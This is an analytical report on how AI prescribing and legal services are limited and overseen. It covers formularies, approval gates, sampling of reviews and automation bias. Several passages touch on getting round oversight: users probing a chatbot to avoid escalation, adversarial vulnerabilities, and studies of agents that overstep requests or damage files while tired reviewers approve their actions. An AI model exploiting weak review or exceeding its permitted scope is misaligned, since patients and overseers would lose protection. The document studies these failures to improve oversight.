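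The treatment of laboratory tests is a more serious inconsistency. In its memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that the formulary excludes drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring, and this was one of its main reasons for not making Doctronic obtain full medical records. Yet the same memorandum lists kidney tests as relevant to metformin and liver tests as relevant to statins, and the formulary includes metformin and five statins. It also includes levothyroxine, a thyroid medicine that doctors dose using blood tests. Doctors disagree about how often patients on statins need tests, but including levothyroxine is hard to defend. These inclusions weaken the office's case against requiring full records.

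The memorandum also shows how easily a rule based on drug names can leave gaps. Its proposed screening for bleeding covers apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel but omits ticagrelor, which is also on the formulary and prevents clots in much the same way as clopidogrel. The office also wanted a recent blood test on file for patients taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic, but not for those taking the other diuretics on the list. A rule for a whole class of medicines would close such gaps if somebody assigned every medicine to the right class. The office's published summary of changes to the contract includes the two removals but neither of these extra checks.

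### Limits in software and limits on paper

A software limit blocks an action before it happens. A contractual limit makes the action a breach, which somebody then has to discover.

| Limit | Source of the limit | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic: no controlled substances | Contract | Hard stops in the software, according to the state |
| Doctronic: listed medicines only | Contract | A formulary check; pharmacy records would show a breach |
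| Doctronic: no use of the waiver for other services | Contract | Contract only |
| Doctronic: no sale of users' data | Contract | Contract only |
| Nolla: preapproved treatments only | Agreement | Software, according to the company |
| Garfield: no case law | The firm's design, which the SRA checked | Software |
| LawFairy: coded rules only | The firm's design | Software |

Software limits and contractual limits are each weak without the other. A firm can remove a software limit overnight, and no licence condition requires Garfield to keep its ban on case law. A limit set only by contract relies on the firm's discipline and the regulator's audits. Both software and a contract enforce Doctronic's formulary. If the company let its AI renew unlisted medicines, it would lose the state's promise not to enforce the ban on unlicensed practice.

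Some breaches are also easier to find than others. If the AI renewed an unlisted medicine, the pharmacy would receive a prescription with the drug's name and a notice that it came from an AI system. A secret sale of users' data would leave no such trace for a pharmacist or state official to notice.

A developer can write some limits as instructions to a language model, which is a middle option between enforcing them in code and only stating them in a document. A model told never to discuss changing a dose will usually comply, but a cleverly worded or just unusual question may lead it to break the instruction. Code that checks a drug's name against a list after the model has finished does not have this weakness.

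Doctronic's protocol does not make clear which of its limits software can guarantee and which depend on a model's judgment. The system must escalate when clinical complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds", but the protocol gives no way to measure complexity. Doctronic also promises that a language model will review every patient interaction. This second model will catch some of the first one's mistakes, but the two may well have some of the same weaknesses. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy tells the public that a clinical tool "cannot carry on" once it meets a condition that forces escalation. Software can guarantee this once the system has recognised the condition, but in many cases a model has to recognise it, and no one can guarantee that it will.

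### How systems and users get around the limits

The language model behind a narrow service can usually discuss almost anything. Doctronic evidently expected some conversations to stray, since its protocol includes monitoring to correct interactions that "deviate from this specific use case". This matters in medicine because conversation can change what a patient does. Suppose the patient on lisinopril mentions feeling dizzy, and the AI replies that dizziness often improves on a lower dose. The AI has not changed her prescription, but she may start cutting her tablets in half. The formal test would catch this only if every sentence counted as an output.

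Designers can reduce the risk by replacing open conversation with set questions. Legion's patients answer "a few targeted questions" about how they are doing. A system that offered only buttons could hardly drift, but patients would have less chance to mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

Hostile users are another problem. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that third-party testers found potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use, although the office concluded that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users.

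Another difficulty is that patients may not notice which parts of a website the licence covers. Doctronic offers a free chatbot and paid video visits on the same site as its renewal tool, but its contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy expressly excludes the chatbot and the visits. A patient might ask the chatbot about chest pain and later renew a prescription without noticing that only the renewal is part of a state-supervised pilot. When she asks for a renewal, Doctronic must tell her that she is dealing with generative AI, how it will use her data and where she can complain, but it does not have to tell her that the contract excludes the rest of the site. Doctronic does need the office's written approval to advertise the contract, so it cannot freely use the state's name to promote its other services.

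A patient could also use the free chatbot to find out which answers would lead to escalation and avoid giving them. Most people who do this will want their usual medicine without the trouble of an appointment, rather than drugs to sell, and they may sincerely think that a little dizziness is no one else's concern.

Doctronic's defences against false information are uneven. The identity check and the label photograph make impersonation difficult, and Surescripts is a source the patient does not control. These sources help to verify the medicine and some possible interactions, two of the eight parts of the history, but the other six depend almost entirely on what the patient reports. Even an honest patient may be wrong, because high blood pressure usually causes no symptoms. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the objection that the AI cannot measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril,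 whereas a pharmacist can.

Doctors also have to trust their patients, but the office concedes in its memorandum that other quick ways to get a prescription provide information that Doctronic lacks. Unlike an AI system conversing by text, an emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember them.

In a legal dispute, the other side provides a partial check on what a client says. If a Garfield client claims payment for goods that never arrived, the customer can file a defence and a judge can hear both of them. The check fails when the customer does not reply, because the court can then give judgment without testing the facts. Garfield's opening letters cost only a few pounds, which may encourage more such claims, but a client still has to pay a court fee to start one. LawFairy's users have no opponent to correct them, so someone who misremembers how long they spent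 abroad will get an answer that is consistent with the wrong dates.

### What narrow services cost their clients

A system that escalated every case would be the safest possible, but it would help nobody. Each restriction sends some people back to the waiting lists or legal bills that the service was supposed to spare them, often the people with the most complicated problems. Doctronic's formulary excludes injectables, so the AI saves very little for a diabetic who takes metformin and injects insulin, because they can renew the metformin but still need a clinician for the insulin. Legion's system may not renew antipsychotics, which is prudent, but people with schizophrenia then have to get their main medicine some other way.

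Doctronic offers a telehealth visit to patients whose medicine is not on the list, and Utah's pilots in general must pass difficult cases to a person. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it writes its agreements so that a company "gains nothing by escalating less". That is a good principle but hard to achieve. A physician's time costs money and the software's costs almost nothing, so a company will always have some financial reason to escalate less.

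Consumers who want human advice after reading LawFairy's eligibility report will have to go to another firm. Legal Futures reported that LawFairy was still developing the partnerships for this. The £149 report may be enough for someone with a clear case, but someone with a borderline case will still need a lawyer after paying for it. LawFairy says it will tell users it identifies as vulnerable to seek advice earlier.

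Garfield's clients receive no advice on the merits of their claims. The Law Society of Scotland article describes the system as checking limitation periods and whether a claim is legally sufficient, so it can presumably warn a client that a debt is too old to sue over. But a solicitor's most valuable advice is sometimes to drop a claim before spending several hundred pounds on court fees, because a judge will not believe the client or because the customer has no money to pay.

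How much this matters depends on the dispute. If a decorator has a signed quote and photographs of the finished job, and the customer has simply stopped answering, the decorator needs the right forms on the right dates. Garfield can supply those for far less than a solicitor would charge. If the customer says the paint is peeling, the decorator mainly needs an opinion on who is likely to win, which Garfield does not give. For a £900 job, though, a solicitor's opinion could cost more than the debt, so the decorator would probably have gone without one anyway.

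## Human approval gates

Limits on scope cannot stop a system from making mistakes within its permitted tasks, such as renewing a listed medicine for a patient who should have stopped taking it. Regulators therefore add approval gates, where the system must wait for a person to approve the next step. The approver may be the client or a professional. As Utah's pilots progress, professionals switch from approving decisions beforehand to reviewing them afterwards, and eventually review only a sample. A later review is not strictly a gate, because the system does not wait for it, but the state relies on it for the same purpose.

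### What a client can approve

Garfield takes no step in a claim until the client approves it. In the American Arbitration Association's August 2025 podcast *Garfield Law*, the founders, Young and Long, explain that at every stage the system shows the client how it has interpreted their documents and what the options are. In Long's example, the system has identified a company number on an invoice as the client's own. If the number belongs to the customer, the client can correct the mistake.

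If the client refuses a step, Garfield does not take it. This is the right default when a letter contains factual errors, but court deadlines keep running while the client hesitates. A client who won't approve a reply to a counterclaim because the wording looks odd could end up worse off than one who approves it without reading it.

The client's approval also serves as the instructions a law firm needs before it sues anybody, so Garfield would need this gate even if its software made no errors.

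But a client's approval is a poor check on legal quality. Young says in the podcast that the facts come from the client, while "the arguments and presentation come from the lawyer". A client can therefore check only the facts. Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* describes an example, the claim of Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance HR consultant who was owed £7,000. Garfield drafted her particulars of claim (the document that sets out the legal basis of a case), her response to a counterclaim and four witness statements. The case depended on the existence and terms of an oral agreement. Taquidir could tell whether a statement described her own conversations correctly. She was much less able to tell whether the particulars covered everything the law requires for a binding oral contract, because she relied on the firm for that knowledge.

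The judge awarded her the full sum. This is some evidence that the papers were good but almost no evidence that the approval gate worked, since a client who approved every draft unread would have got the same result.

Garfield's clients also approve their claims without receiving an opinion on whether the claims will succeed. When a Law Gazette journalist questioned Garfield's chat in 2026, it replied that it was not a lawyer and could not give legal advice, and recommended instructing a solicitor. The approval gate is stronger when the user is a law firm chasing debts for its own clients, because a lawyer then approves the claim. Young says such firms make up a sizeable share of Garfield's users.

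### How Garfield's lawyers have reviewed its work

Young launched Garfield in stages, which at first added a second gate. In May 2025 he told Legal IT Insider that he was "checking everything before it goes out" and would later move to sampling (*UK regulator gives green light to tech-only law firm Garfield.Law*). The Law Gazette said that checking everything would clearly not be viable if the system took off. That August, the podcast's host still introduced Young as the solicitor who reviews all the platform's outputs, and Young said the firm was having quarterly check-ins with the SRA.

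Later accounts are harder to reconcile. *A Spotter's Guide to the AI Law Firm* (Wooff, 2026) calls Young the "oversight layer" who reviews AI-generated content and handles escalations. But it also says that a document goes out once the user is comfortable with it, which suggests that at least some letters now go out without Young's approval. *A British AI law firm just won a court case* (Owens, 2026) says that Garfield prepared every document for Taquidir's trial "without any human lawyer involvement", though this may only mean that no lawyer drafted them.

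The volume of work would not have forced Young to stop reading every document. Garfield says that users started more than 600 claims in just over a year, or about two per working day. If each claim produced five documents, Young would have had roughly 11 a day to read, which one solicitor could do in a morning. So if he has moved to sampling, it was probably because he trusted the system or wanted letters to go out faster. Garfield advertises that users can start a claim at three in the morning, and those who do will not want to wait hours for his approval.

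### Professional review before and after the act

Utah requires one physician to approve each Doctronic renewal in the first phase. For Nolla's acne prescriptions, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires approval from two independent Utah-licensed physicians, so either can block a prescription.

Unlike clients, these physicians know which side effects matter and which medicines interact badly, and they can judge whether the AI's decision fits the information it has collected. They are less able to judge whether that information is true or complete. If a patient forgot to mention a fainting spell and the AI did not ask about it, the physician will probably read a file that doesn't mention it.

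When a physician refuses to approve a prescription, it does not go out, and the patient can ask for a free telehealth consultation with a human physician. The refusal also gives the state evidence about the AI. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, reviewers analyse each disagreement between the AI and the physician and rate its risk with an established academic scoring procedure.

In the next stage, the AI sends the prescription first and a physician reviews it afterwards. Doctronic's physicians must do this soon after the AI issues a renewal, and Nolla's must do it weekly. The reviewer sees much the same file and can judge the same things as before, but rejecting a prescription now means phoning the patient or the pharmacy. This works quite well for mistakes that cause harm slowly. If a physician objects to a 90-day statin renewal after a week, the patient has taken at most seven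 days' doses and can return or discard the rest. Later review doesn't help a patient who has an allergic reaction to the first dose. A law firm has even less room for correction, because it cannot recall a letter that mistakenly admits part of the other side's case.

In the last stage, physicians review only a sample of cases. For pilots like Nolla's, Utah requires monthly audits of at least 10% of cases, plus immediate review of every reported adverse event or clinical disagreement. Up to 90% of cases therefore get no physician review unless someone reports a problem.

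### The arithmetic of review

If an AI system makes 1,000 decisions a day and a professional needs three minutes to check each one, checking them all takes 50 hours. If a physician can do this work attentively for six hours a day, the company needs more than eight physicians, and twice as many under Nolla's rule of two. Even three minutes is short, because Doctronic's AI takes an eight-part history and a physician would have about 22 seconds for each part.

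The cost of human approval matters most for cheap services. If a solicitor's time costs £200 an hour, a three-minute check costs £10, which is five times what Garfield charges for its politest letter (£2).

Reviewing only a sample takes fewer hours but misses most of the errors. Suppose five of the 1,000 decisions are wrong. A 10% random sample has a 90% chance of leaving out any particular error and about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of leaving out all five, so it has about a 41% chance of including at least one.

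| Share of decisions reviewed | Hours of review per day | Average number of the five errors in the sample | Chance of at least one error in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 0.5 | 41% |
| 20% | 10 | 1 | 67% |
| 50% | 25 | 2.5 | 97% |
| 100% | 50 | 5 | 100% |

The table's figures hold only if reviewers recognise every error they see. If they recognise only half, their chance of catching at least one error in a 10% sample falls to about 23%, and even if they review everything, they miss two or three of the five errors on an average day.

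Sampling is much better at measuring an error rate than at protecting individual patients. Over 20 working days, a 10% sample covers 2,000 of 20,000 decisions and includes, on average, ten of the 100 wrong ones. A regulator who saw ten errors could be fairly confident that the true rate was between about 0.2% and 0.9%, and would soon notice if it rose to 2%. But about 90 people would have received a wrong decision that nobody reviewed.

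### How often reviewers catch errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard contrary information. A 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested for it in 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

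The physicians who received sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received partly faulty advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The scores average all six cases, but only three had faulty advice, so the loss on those three was probably about twice as large. The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether faulty advice was worse than no advice. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong recommendations reduced accuracy to well below its unaided level.

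Another review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The AI was simulated and wrong far more often than a licensed product should be, so these numbers do not predict what would happen in a clinic. The build-up of trust is realistic, though, because a physician who reviews renewals will normally see a long run of correct ones before a dangerous one.

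AI advice can also make physicians more accurate overall while leading some of them into new mistakes. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer questions alone, then showed them an AI's answer with its sources and let them revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

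In 48 cases, the physician started out right and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 31 of them. They did so in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the AI's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These groups are small, and the physicians' own ratings determined which cases fell into each, so the sources may not have caused the whole difference. A reviewer at an approval gate is probably in a weaker position than these physicians, because they had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, while someone who approves renewals starts from the AI's recommendation.

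*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that pathology experts estimating the share of tumour cells in tissue samples abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 AI-supported assessments, about 7%. That figure understates how often they gave way when they could have made this mistake, because the 560 include all the assessments in which the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start. The dermatologists made the same mistake in only 3% of their decisions (23 of 736), but in more than a third of the cases where it was possible. The pathology study's more useful finding is that experts under time pressure gave in to the AI no more often, but their errors were larger.

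Together, the studies suggest that professional review catches a fair share of errors but misses too many to be the only safeguard. It seems to miss more when the AI's answer is harder to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to the AI as independent checking gets harder, and that the AI's explanations do not reliably help. This is a reason to worry about Doctronic's reviewers, who may have no recent laboratory results to compare with the AI's conclusion.

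### Approval as a habit

People in the medical experiments considered a few dozen cases at most, whereas people at a busy gate approve hundreds. The best data on approvals at that volume come from AI coding agents that ask the user's permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. The figure alone is weak evidence that users approve carelessly, because most of the commands are harmless and should be approved.

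During a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

There are reasons to discount this result. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, while a physician with a licence at stake should read more carefully. Anthropic also published the study to justify replacing most of these requests with an automated check. But the decline over a session is worrying for any gate that handles many requests, and each of the eight physicians in the example above would make about 120 decisions a day.

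Ordinary consumers do somewhat better, though not well. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved every action individually let through 40% of these oversteps (96 of 238). Another group, who could set rules in advance, such as never letting the assistant spend money, blocked even fewer. They mostly chose the rule "ask me" and then approved the actions when prompted.

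Many users stop reading requests. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Anthropic's agent let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and do so more often as they gain experience. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging users' files, lists user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of these the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the command would do. Garfield's clients face a problem like the second when they approve a court document whose legal effect they do not understand.

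Experienced users may have learned when to trust the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that they also interrupt it more often, so they may have changed how they supervise it rather than stopped supervising. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver instead of growing trust.

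This ambiguity is awkward for Utah, which treats physicians' agreement with the AI as evidence that the state can relax their review. A physician who approved every renewal without reading it would agree with the AI every time.

Green (2021), a scholar of public policy, made a broader version of this criticism before AI agents existed. He surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight required. He argued that requiring it anyway is harmful because it makes a faulty system look safe and lets vendors and agencies avoid blame for the results. Green proposed that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, then submit both for public review before adopting the algorithm.

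Utah meets part of this standard. It publishes its agreements and makes companies justify each use, but the public could not comment on Doctronic's agreement before the state signed it. The state's published safeguards also focus on how well the AI performs. Outside auditors examine logs of the AI's decisions and stress-test its guardrails, but the office describes no comparable test of the physicians who review the AI.

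### Making review more reliable

One such test would be for a company to slip invented renewal requests with known mistakes into a physician's queue and count how many the physician rejects, much as Anthropic's study did with a single command. The software would have to stop any planted request that the physician approved from reaching a pharmacy. It would take time to plant enough errors for a precise estimate, since a physician who catches 18 of 20 might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the fakes, so someone would have to keep inventing realistic ones. Even so, this is probably the cheapest way to find out whether a high agreement rate reflects a good AI or an inattentive physician.

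Adding a second reviewer, as Utah does for Nolla, helps less than it seems to. If two physicians each independently catch 70% of errors, together they catch 91%. In practice they will often miss the same errors, because both see the same photographs and recommendation, and each may be less careful because the other is also checking. The benefit would be greater if one of them chose a treatment before seeing the AI's recommendation.

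Another remedy is to ask less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two imaginary safeguards for a coding agent, one that consults a human five times and one that does so 300 times. The one that asks 300 times lets a malicious action through because the reviewer has stopped reading by then. The paper concludes that the safest rate of escalation is below 100%. Anthropic's figures are consistent with this. Its users reject only 3% of requests to run a command but 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before it starts work. Users are evidently reading the plans, though they may reject them partly as a matter of taste.

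*The 2026 Singapore Consensus* also lists reviewing plans and flagging irreversible actions among the alternatives to yes-or-no approval. For a debt claim, the client would have to consider carefully before issuing proceedings or accepting a settlement, but could give less attention to a polite reminder. A gate at the right step can still fail if it shows the wrong information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the action itself may not show what an approver needs to know. For instance, a client about to issue a claim needs to see the court fee and the customer's financial position as well as the claim form.

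Professionals can focus their attention in the same way. Suppose four of the day's five errors fall among the 100 riskiest renewals, such as those for blood thinners or for patients with several conditions. A physician who spends five hours on those 100 will see four errors, whereas a random sample of the same size would contain one every other day on average. Young's plan for risk-based sampling at Garfield follows this logic. The company would still have to sample the other 900 at random, because it may be wrong about which cases are risky.

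Utah has one more check. Once Doctronic's AI is allowed to send renewals directly, they go to a pharmacist who, unlike Doctronic's physicians, does not work for the company. The pharmacist can refer any renewal to a physician. The pharmacist may also know the patient and may have noticed that another doctor recently prescribed something new.

The state could make the pharmacist's check stronger. It says it designs the pilots to change pharmacists' work as little as possible, which avoids burdening them but gives them no extra time to review AI renewals. Pharmacists who fill hundreds of prescriptions a day can also get tired. A pharmacist who doubts a renewal can contact a physician directly, but that physician is at the company whose AI renewed the prescription.

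The closest thing Garfield has to the pharmacist's check is review by the other side's lawyer, and then by the judge. Young was pleased that both had scrutinised the papers in Taquidir's case without comment, and her barrister, Dominic Li, also worked from them. But Owens says almost all of Garfield's cases settle before a hearing, so an outside lawyer or a judge will rarely examine its work this closely.

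## Widening, changing and ending the permission

Each of Utah's pilots starts with physicians checking every AI prescription, and the state relaxes this review in stages as results come in. Companies have good reason to want less review. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's note on the Doctronic pilot, gives the price of a renewal as $4. If a physician costs $120 an hour and spends three minutes on each request, the check alone costs $6, and Doctronic would lose money on every renewal until the state lets it drop the check.

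### How the stages work

Doctronic's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has three phases. For the first 250 patients, a Utah physician reviews each prescription renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends the renewal and a physician reviews it afterwards. After that, reviewers look at 5–10% of renewals each month and analyse escalated cases every quarter.

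The contract lists things to measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI and how often patients or pharmacists ask for a physician, but it sets no pass mark for any of them. Read literally, the contract lets Doctronic advance by headcount alone. But in their April reply to the medical board, published by the Utah Department of Commerce, officials said that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before leaving phase 1. The AI office also says that it must approve the move, so in practice the office decides, without a published threshold.

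According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, each medication group now advances separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions within that group. This is a clear improvement, because under the old rule blood thinners could have advanced after 250 patients had renewed only statins and blood pressure tablets.

If the groups match the nine classes in the signed formulary, physicians will check at least 2,250 renewals before every group has left phase 1. Some groups may never leave it, since few people are likely to renew glaucoma drops through a chatbot. Results for a whole group can also obscure differences between its medicines. The blood-thinning class contains five medicines, and 250 renewals might include hardly any ticagrelor.

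According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the psychiatry clinic Legion Health's AI passes only if physicians agree with it in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. For Nolla Health's acne prescriptions, ASCO AI in Oncology reports a stage of 100 patients followed by one of 500.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
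| Review before the prescription goes out | 250 patients; now 250 prescriptions per medication group | 250 requests | 100 patients |
| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | 500 patients |
| Long-term review | 5–10% of renewals each month | Monthly random sample | Regular samples |
| Published pass mark | None | Agreement above 98%, then above 99% | Agreement of at least 95% and no missed hard stops |

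Press accounts of these stages differ from the contract and the state's guidance. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase 2 as a check on 10% of cases, but the contract requires physicians to review every decision for those 1,000 patients. For Nolla, ASCO AI in Oncology describes approval by one physician and then daily reviews, while the state's guidance requires two physicians and then weekly reviews. The state's version is safer to rely on because the ASCO account draws on a company press release.

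### Doctronic's first five months

In May 2026 the state published a data sheet on the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* both report its main figures. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time. In the remaining 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, and a second physician then reviewed the case. The first or second physician approved 97% of the recommended renewals. Physicians judged 31% of the escalations overly cautious.

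Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals. They have licences to protect, so there is no reason to assume that they approved bad renewals. But they know their employer needs a high agreement rate to reach the next phase.

Neither outlet gives the number of cases behind these percentages, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The pilot was still in a phase designed for 250 patients, so the total was probably a few hundred at most. The smaller the sample, the less precise the percentages are. If physicians reviewed 100 recommended renewals and agreed with 91, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 84% to 96%. With 1,000 reviews, the range would shrink to roughly 89% to 93%.

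The 97% figure is flattering because a second opinion could only raise it. No second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had approved. If one had, and had wanted more information in 9% of them, both physicians would have approved only about 83% of the AI's recommendations (0.91 × 0.91).

Escalations also count as decisions, and including them lowers the score. If the published percentages cover all cases, the first physician agreed with the AI in about 85% of them:

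**0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.69 ≈ 0.85**

On the same figures, physicians thought about 74% of all requests were fit to renew, so a system that approved everything would have agreed with them 74% of the time. Doctronic's AI agreed with them 85% of the time, but most of that agreement is due to most requests being routine.

With an agreement rate of 91%, Doctronic would miss the pass marks in both the Legion and Nolla pilots. With the 97% version of the rate, it would meet Nolla's but still miss Legion's. Any pass mark therefore needs a definition of who counts as agreeing. Otherwise, the company and the state can argue about that definition after seeing the results.

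A good defence of the 91% is that clinicians were agreeing with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, as the State of Utah reported in slides for the medical board's June meeting. If so, the AI is about as predictable as another physician, and a regulator can hardly expect physicians to agree with it more often than with each other.

Legion's 98% pass mark requires just that, unless psychiatric refills for stable patients produce much less disagreement than Doctronic's broad formulary. They may well do so, because the task is narrower. But a company can also reach 98% if tired or trusting reviewers stop objecting, so a very high pass mark rewards companies that have such reviewers.

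### What 250 cases can prove

A regulator that relies on a small trial may miss serious errors because they are rare, or may approve a mediocre system that beat the pass mark by luck.

If the system makes a serious error, such as renewing a blood thinner for someone who is bleeding, in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance of seeing no such errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Seeing none in 250 cases rules out, with 95% confidence, any rate above about 1.2%. Seeing none in 1,250 cases, the total for phases 1 and 2 under Doctronic's original plan, lowers that limit to 0.24%.

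Suppose the true rate of serious errors is 0.5%, or 50 in 10,000 renewals. The system would then have about a 29% chance of completing 250 cases without a serious error, but only about a 0.2% chance of completing 1,250, so the full trial would almost certainly reveal at least one. But most of the evidence comes from phase 2, when the AI's prescriptions have already gone out.

These limits assume that reviewers notice every serious error, but the experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt this. If reviewers notice half, finding no serious errors in 250 cases rules out only serious-error rates above about 2.4%.

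The calculation also assumes that cases are independent, but Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that many users come straight back to renew a second or third medicine. At three medicines each, 84 people would supply more than 250 prescriptions. If the AI misses one patient's kidney disease, it may get all three of that patient's renewals wrong, and the state can learn very little from 84 people about how often this happens. The old rule was better in this respect because it counted patients.

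Luck could affect whether Legion's AI meets the pass marks. The AI can have at most four disagreements in 250 requests to score above 98%, and at most nine in 1,000 to score above 99%.

| True rate of disagreement | Chance of passing the first 250 | Chance of passing the next 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% |
| 2% | 44% | Under 1% |
| 3% | 13% | Under 0.1% |

A system with a true disagreement rate of 2% does not meet the first standard, yet it has a 44% chance of passing the first stage. It would almost certainly fail over the next 1,000 requests, but by then it would have issued about 20 prescriptions that a physician disagreed with, and patients might already have taken the medicine. Even a decent system, with a true rate of 1%, has only about a 41% chance of passing both stages.

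The office says that missing a benchmark "stops the advance", but it does not say in its guidance whether a company may collect another 250 cases and try again. If it may, the benchmark becomes much easier to pass. With three attempts, the system with 2% disagreement would pass the first stage about 82% of the time.

Nolla's results depend more on chance because they cover fewer cases. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, the company says that clinicians agree with more than 96% of its AI's treatment recommendations. A system with a true agreement rate of exactly 96% would miss a 95% pass mark in about one in five trials of 100 cases. A system with Doctronic's 91% rate would pass about one in ten such trials. The state's guidance refers to proving agreement across "hundreds of cases", which would reduce the effect of chance.

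Nolla's other condition is that its AI miss no hard stops, but how much a perfect record shows depends on how many patients should trigger one. If ten of the first 100 patients are pregnant, under 18 or otherwise excluded, an AI that misses 10% of such patients on average would still have about a 35% chance of catching all ten. Nolla could test this much more reliably by running several hundred invented patients with hidden exclusions through the system before it treats anyone.

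In Phase 3, reviewers are instead checking whether a system that was safe has become worse. Suppose Doctronic handles 1,000 renewals a month and reviewers read 5% of them. If the rate of serious errors jumps to 1%, a month's sample of 50 cases has only a 39% chance of including one. Reaching a 95% chance would take about six months, and by then around 60 patients would have received a dangerous renewal. Reading 10% would halve the delay. Sampling more heavily after every software change, when a sudden jump is most likely, would shorten it with fewer extra reviews.

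### Why agreement is not correctness

The American College of Physicians told Utah's medical board that agreement rates do not, by themselves, establish that the AI is safe to work alone. A simple model shows why. Suppose the AI makes the right yes-or-no decision in a fraction *a* of cases, the physician does so in a fraction *b*, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

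**Agreement = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)**

If the AI and the physician are each right 95% of the time, they agree in 90.5% of cases, which is close to Doctronic's published figure. In that case, many of the disagreements are the physician's mistakes, and the AI is right more often than it agrees with the physician.

Agreement rises when the physician tends to miss the AI's mistakes. If an AI is wrong in 6% of cases, and a physician accepts every correct decision but catches only a quarter of the wrong ones, they agree in 98.5% of cases. That beats Legion's first pass mark, although the AI makes 600 mistakes in every 10,000 decisions. The AI with 90.5% agreement is right slightly more often (95% of the time against 94%), yet its score is eight points lower.

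At Doctronic, the AI's mistakes and the physician's are likely to be related, because the physician reads the information the AI collected. The question on the data sheet was whether renewal was appropriate given that information. If no recent kidney test is available, a physician can correctly answer yes even though the patient's kidneys are failing.

Physicians are also an uneven standard, and an AI that matched them perfectly could repeat their errors. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that when ordinary clinics renew long-term medicines, a covering clinician often works through a queue of requests with little individual review of recent tests or changes in the patient's condition. The office raised this in Doctronic's defence, arguing that the AI should not have to meet a standard that several ordinary channels fail to meet. But it acknowledged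 that this practice contributes to medication errors.

Agreement rates also count every disagreement equally, whether the physician would have liked a more recent cholesterol test or spotted a dangerous drug interaction. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that Doctronic had used a published risk scale to rate the cases in which its AI and physicians disagreed, and that none was rated above "minor-to-moderate" risk. These ratings are better evidence of safety than the 91% agreement rate, although the company supplied the analysis and it covers only the problems that a reviewer noticed.

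Someone would have to follow the patients to find out whether the decisions were right. The state could ask a sample of them about side effects a month after each renewal, or compare their hospital visits with those of similar people who renewed through a clinic. The comparison would need care, because people who choose to renew through an AI may be younger or healthier than average. The office concedes in its memorandum that it does not know how its users differ from other patients.

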